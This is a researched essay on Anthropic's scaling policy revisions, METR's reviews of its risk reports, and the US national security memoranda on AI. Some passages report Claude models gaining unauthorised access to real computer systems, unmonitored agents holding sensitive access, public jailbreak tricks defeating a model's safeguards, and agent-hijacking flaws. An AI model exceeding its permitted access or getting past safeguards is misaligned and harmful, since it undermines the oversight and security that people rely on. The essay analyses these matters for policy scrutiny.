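After training a new model, Anthropic first checks whether it is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model meets this standard if its Effective Compute has risen at least fourfold, or if six months of other improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, have accumulated. Effective Compute expresses better performance as an equivalent increase in training computation. For example, a model trained with twice the computation and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the Effective Compute. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can order them.

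A model that reaches either mark gets a comprehensive assessment, which should take about a month. Staff must show that the model is unlikely to reach any Capability Threshold, an ability that triggers stronger safeguards. They map out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and test whether it has the necessary skills. They test a version without safety training, since a thief or a skilled user might get around the model's refusals. They also give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Finally, they informally forecast how much the model's test results will improve before the next assessment.

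Anthropic puts the findings in a Capability Report, which argues that the model is far enough below the thresholds. Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decide to deploy the model, it stays under ASL-2. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

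If the staff can't make that case, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold, even if nobody has shown that it has. This is the policy's best feature because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Hinton demanded in 2026, though Anthropic only has to convince itself.

The company must then put ASL-3 safeguards in place and describe them in a Safeguards Report, which goes to Amodei and Kaplan for approval. Staff must also check that the model doesn't need ASL-4, for which version 2.0 did not yet define thresholds.

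If ASL-3 isn't ready, Anthropic can use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. It might block some answers, pass questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or store the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures aren't enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete its weights. Until ASL-3 security is in place, it must also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

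### Weapons and automated research

Version 2.0 has two Capability Thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Assuming these people have funding and up to a year, Anthropic compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It fixed the date so that newer models wouldn't change the baseline. A model over this threshold needs both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3.

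The other threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic puts a number on the acceleration. It estimates that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training run were worth 3 times. Together:

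4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year.

Progress counts as dramatic if two years of 35-fold growth happen in one. Because growth multiplies, that means 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth in a year, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000.

The threshold depends on the factor of 3, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in that estimate. If the true factor were 2, the yearly rate would be about 23.5 and the threshold about 550.

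A model over the research threshold needed at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require more, including a strong argument that the model wouldn't pursue goals of its own against its developers' wishes. The danger was that AI might improve faster than anyone could test it. Anthropic could establish that a model was below the threshold by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

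Anthropic set no threshold for cyber-attacks. It promised to keep investigating them, on the grounds that the same abilities might help defenders.

### What changed from version 1.0

In version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 turned this into a checkpoint. If a model can do software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its preparations, but doesn't automatically apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3.

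Anthropic also replaced prespecified tests with the affirmative case in the Capability Report. It argued that such tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Full assessments could now be six months apart instead of three, because the old timetable had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better testing.

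Some of these changes dealt with rules that Anthropic had broken. In its first review of its own compliance, published alongside the new policy, Anthropic reported four lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy without updating the policy, although the old wording arguably required an update. Some evaluations left out standard ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that version 1.0 called for.

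Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay, which staff used to improve the tests. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model can make it look safe when it isn't. Anthropic said it would track those gaps. It responded to the late evaluations by allowing more time for them, and to the problem with the safety margin by no longer requiring a specific margin. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but the policy doesn't bind it tightly if it can relax the rules it finds hard to follow.

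A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a Capability Threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate. Version 1.0 also had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

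The reasoning holds for a single company. But if every developer's policy had the same footnote, one reckless company could release all the others from their promises, which is how Tegmark feared a race would work.

### The charge of subjectivity

On 23 October, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to detect and achieve. SaferAI said outsiders could no longer check whether the company had kept its commitments and would have to trust its judgement.

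In an online discussion of the new policy, another critic complained that Anthropic no longer fixed its tests in advance, that Amodei could clear a model himself despite his commercial interest in releasing it, and that the conditions that triggered safeguards had become subjective. Another participant replied that version 1.0 hadn't specified its tests in full either. Amodei and Kaplan rule on a model only after staff have argued in a report that it is below the threshold. They can reject that argument, but they can't overrule staff who think the model has crossed the threshold.

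The critic withdrew the first two complaints but kept the third. Version 1.0 had at least aimed for an objective trigger, which was a model passing half of the autonomy tasks. Under version 2.0, the trigger was whether Anthropic found its own argument convincing.

The reply about Amodei matches the policy's text, but it offers limited comfort because the people who write the report work for him. The same participant noticed a gap in the policy, which sets no time limit on the interim measures. Anthropic could therefore run a model under them indefinitely if it never managed to meet ASL-3 itself.

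Both sides have a case on subjectivity. A fixed test is useful only if it measures the right thing, and in 2024 nobody knew how to write such a test for automated research. But even a poor fixed test has an advantage when a company judges for itself whether it must stop. If the test is triggered too early, the company has to explain publicly why it is continuing.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

The rule about the burden of proof took effect in practice within eight months, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out. Version 2.0 required the upgrade in that situation, and Anthropic made it despite some disadvantage to itself. This is the strongest evidence that the policy affected what the company did.

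The safeguards had weaknesses. Version 2.0 of the policy did not require ASL-3 security to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic edited a footnote in version 2.2 to extend this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

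### The research threshold in early 2026

The research threshold proved harder to judge than weapons capabilities, where testers can at least compare what people achieve with and without a model. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

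Critics predicted this problem in 2024. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, reports that models were scoring near the top of Anthropic's tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model fell short. The company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

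Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it kept models from pursuing goals of their own. As a precaution, it published a report on that question for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had practised the previous autumn with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

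### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old RSP required specific safeguards for each level of ability, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked them. Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment. An appendix on competitors kept a much narrower one, to delay development if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

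In place of the old rules, Anthropic would publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models every three to six months. It would bring in outside reviewers in some cases.

Anthropic made the change because it no longer believed that stopping by itself would make the world safer if its competitors carried on. Amodei had made the same argument in January. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

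That is true, as the 2024 footnote confirms, but the warning was in small print near the end of version 2.0, while the promise was in the opening paragraph. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, had understood the policy to mean that if Anthropic thought its tools were advancing faster than its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as going back on commitments, and asked how far Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on them. In the second part, he complained that only soft commitments and aspirations were left.

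Anthropic can still pause if it chooses to. It clarified this in version 3.1 that April, after readers found the wording unclear. It also clarified that the research threshold refers to AI abilities advancing twice as fast, not to researchers becoming twice as productive. Researchers could do twice as much work without doubling the pace of progress if they were short of computing power.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI then reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. No rule forced Anthropic to slow down, and it decided for itself how much and for how long.

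Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in mid-November. It changed the research threshold again, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic must now mark where it has removed material from a public Risk Report and show the full text to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the full text.

### METR's reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report

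The new system depends on the Risk Reports, because Anthropic's published reasoning has replaced most of the old rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers its models up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also openly acknowledged mistakes, including, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to find them valuable.

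METR, which came up with the idea for the RSP, then examined the arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples missing from the public version.

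This offers little reassurance, since it holds only until the models improve. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR got much more access for its work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under version 2.0, which defined its threshold differently, that much doubt would have required Anthropic to act as if the models had crossed it.

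Outsiders can't easily tell how close Anthropic's models are to automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry about research methods, and some of the evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it. But without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views.

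## The National Security Memorandum of 24 October

On 24 October 2024, nine days after Anthropic rewrote its policy, President Biden signed NSM-25, the first US national security memorandum on AI. Anthropic decides how much evidence about its models outsiders can see, but the US government now planned to gather some of that evidence itself. The memorandum is a presidential order to federal agencies. It doesn't bind companies, and a later president can withdraw it.

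The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to put powerful AI to use in its national security agencies, with safeguards; and to work with other countries on international rules. The first resembles Amodei's proposal that democracies should build powerful AI first, but under the third, the memorandum also directs the State Department to plan how to engage with competitors.

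### Testing models before release

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, the main government contact for AI developers. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. It would check whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The institute would give its findings to the developer and the president's national security adviser.

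Some tests require classified information. For example, a tester can't judge whether a chatbot gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon without knowing the right answers. Biden therefore gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, and classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence. Both had 120 days to develop ways of testing models quickly. By day 180, the Energy Department had to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it would also test versions that it had modified to make them more capable.

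Biden gave agencies 210 days to plan classified tests of AI models on biological and chemical weapons, and 270 days to set up a pilot project. The plan had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development.

### Spies, visas and procurement

A spy who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. NSM-25 counted weights among "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to recreate or use. The committee that screens foreign investments would consider whether a deal gave foreigners access to such information. Officials had 90 days to recommend how intelligence priorities should cover foreign threats to the AI industry, and 180 days to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the industry's supply chain. NSM-25 did not set a security standard for the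 companies themselves, though Anthropic's policy set one for Anthropic.

Biden also declared bringing in foreigners highly skilled in AI a national security priority, and told agencies to look for ways to process their visas faster. Agencies would consider the needs of large AI models when planning computing facilities, and the White House would coordinate faster permits for data centres and power lines. A working group would recommend simpler procurement rules so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete for government work.

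### What the Framework prohibited

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued the same day, covers AI inside national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. It bars agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to do any of the following:

- profile, target or track people solely for exercising their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
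- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- detect a person's emotions, without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
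- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning
- "remove a human 'in the loop'" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Two of these prohibitions forbid only what was already unlawful, and those on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allow AI use under certain conditions. The nuclear rule is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform the president's decision.

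Other uses counted as high-impact and required safeguards. These were uses in which officials would rely mainly on the AI's output when taking a step that might seriously endanger national security, rights, privacy or safety. The Framework lists activities that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone and work on sensitive nuclear or biological materials.

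### One case: a suspected terrorist

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI system to help decide which travellers to classify as suspected terrorists. The Framework prohibits the system if it flags people solely for their speech or the groups they join. If it uses other evidence, such as payments to a known bomb-maker, it is presumptively high-impact as long as it significantly influences a classification that could affect someone's liberty or ability to enter the country.

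The agency must first write down what the system is for, why it is better than the alternatives, how it could fail and whether its data are good enough. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency shouldn't use the system. The agency must then test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it.

Testing under realistic conditions matters because terrorists are rare. Suppose the system screens a million travellers, ten of whom are terrorists. If it catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 of the 10,010 people it flags are innocent. The same system would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of terrorists and ordinary travellers.

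The agency must also look for harmful bias, for example by comparing error rates between ethnic groups. It must train its analysts, guard against them trusting the system too much, and make particular people accountable for the decisions. It must then keep monitoring the system and list it in an annual inventory for the national security adviser.

The Framework does very little for the traveller. It provides for telling federal employees when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their jobs, and for a human to reconsider the decision where practicable, but it has no equivalent for a suspected terrorist. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

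The agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive one or more safeguards for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to consult civil liberties officials or other relevant staff, and determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told of a waiver within three days. The only public disclosure would be an annual count of waivers.

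The Framework left autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, which First Amendment Watch quotes in part, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but that doesn't mean a person must approve every strike.

### Whether agencies could police themselves

Supporters saw NSM-25 as a balance between using AI quickly and using it with restraint. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went further and argued that restraint would help agencies move faster. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) quotes him as saying that "uncertainty breeds caution", meaning that officials who don't know what the rules allow will avoid the technology.

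The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the policy had few substantive safeguards and was "allowing agencies to decide for themselves" how to reduce the risks. Patrick Toomey, of the ACLU's National Security Project, said the policy lacked transparency, independent oversight and ways for individuals to hold agencies accountable.

The ACLU understated the safeguards, which were fairly detailed and, as Liang points out, included prohibitions that agencies couldn't waive. But it was right about oversight, because the agency that wanted a system would itself judge whether the system was high-impact, whether the benefits outweighed the risks and whether to grant a waiver. Officials might welcome clear rules for the reasons Sullivan gave, but that doesn't address the complaint that nobody outside the executive branch would enforce them. Anthropic's policy had the same weakness,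 but an intelligence agency can also classify the evidence.

### The deadlines and the change of president

Donald Trump won the election 12 days after Biden signed NSM-25 and took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the signing. Most of the work the memorandum required was due after Trump took office.

| Day | Date | Task due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Set up the procurement working group |
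| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Form a coordination group of Chief AI Officers |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Appoint Chief AI Officers and AI Governance Boards where agencies had none |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Meet on faster visas; review intelligence priorities |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Develop the NSA's cyber tests and the Energy Department's nuclear tests |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Test two frontier models; apply the safeguards to high-impact AI |
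| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Report to the president on model tests and other progress |

On 19 November 2024, less than a month after the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. On 18 December the two institutes published tests of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison.

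That brings the number of models tested to two by day 55, but the memorandum did not lead to both tests. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the tests before its release were done under the agreements of August 2024. The institute also published a second draft of its guidance on preventing misuse of AI models in January 2025, days before the change of president.

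Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed his policy of American dominance in AI. The review covered NSM-25 because it carried out a task from the revoked order, but Trump didn't rescind the memorandum until June 2026, after its last deadline, day 540, had passed.

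It is hard to tell how much agencies did in the meantime, because many of the tasks ended in classified tests or in reports to the president. A lack of public results therefore doesn't prove that agencies neglected them. Testing of AI models for nuclear risks did continue in some form. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency on a program to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Their partnership predated NSM-25.

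### What became of the AI Safety Institute

In late 2024 Liang thought the institute might survive the change of president, because it had bipartisan support and because committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to give it a basis in law. Congress didn't pass the bills before its term ended. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

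The centre remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It dropped "safety" from its name and took on more work on foreign AI. NSM-25 had also called for tests to cover discrimination, privacy and free expression where appropriate, but these were no longer priorities.

In its new role, the centre tested both American and Chinese AI systems in 2025. OpenAI reported that September that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Combined with a known trick for hijacking AI agents, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Weeks later the centre published an evaluation reporting that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones and much easier to hijack.

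### NSPM-11

Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which included the Framework. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, use products from several companies and make commanders and agency heads accountable for the results.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* justifies the change mainly by claiming that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The first claim has some basis in the text, if the Framework's instruction to Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion counts as such a mandate. The second has almost none, since NSM-25 directed the procurement group to seek a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. Agencies may have become dependent on one company anyway, but not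 because of Biden's instructions.

**Prohibited uses.** NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the nine bans, but it forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It drops the nuclear rule, although Congress had written a similar principle into the annual defence act in December 2024. In the suspected terrorist example, the agency would still have to test that the system worked, but NSPM-11 itself doesn't require it to compare errors between ethnic groups or weigh the benefits against the risks to travellers.

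**Civil liberties.** NSPM-11 promises to respect the Constitution and the laws that protect the privacy of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. EPIC also complains that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little idea how. This second objection is the best criticism of the new text, because the Framework, for all its loopholes, gave officials specific things to check.

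NSM-25 had no rule about suppliers switching off or altering their products. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

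The rule followed a dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld one such designation in September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, though a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

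The government has a reasonable case for limiting a company's power to switch off its models, since soldiers can't rely on a system that its maker might disable in the middle of an operation. But a company may also need to correct a dangerous fault quickly, and now has to wait for approval. On the separate question of what the models may be used for, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes that NSPM-11 doesn't settle who decides which uses are lawful. He thinks Congress should.

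**Testing.** Nguyen also contrasts Biden's voluntary tests at a civilian agency with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. That is broadly right, but the two memoranda mostly deal with different questions. The AI Safety Institute tested whether a model could endanger the public, while NSM-25 already left each agency to test the systems it wanted to use. NSPM-11 builds up this agency testing with standard methods and a test range, and doesn't mention the institute's successor. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a separate executive order of 2 June, which dealt with part of the danger to the public by setting up voluntary assessments of models' hacking abilities.

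### Continuity or a change of direction

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He approved of its emphasis on human accountability but doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it. He also asked what the country would gain by depriving itself of one of its leading AI companies.

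Other commentators were more favorable. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the plans to update military policies and recruit technical staff. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, interpreted NSPM-11 and the executive order of 2 June together as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration's early hands-off approach to AI companies.

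Klare's description fits the executive order better than NSPM-11, which mostly tightens the government's control over its suppliers. Horowitz is right that both presidents wanted faster adoption with a human chain of command. His reading is less accurate on civil liberties, because a general promise replaced a list of bans and required checks.

### The replacement rules

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write much of what was missing. The Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, and other officials had to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. Neither document seemed to be public by early December. They may exist anyway, since the government doesn't publish all its rules for such systems.

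The new policy could restore some of the Framework's requirements. NSPM-11 calls for it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and Trump's budget office kept provisions on high-impact uses, impact assessments and waivers when it rewrote those rules in April 2025.

The directive is more urgent. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warned in July that there was still no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" and argued for updating the existing definitions. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027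 and begin initial operations by 1 October.
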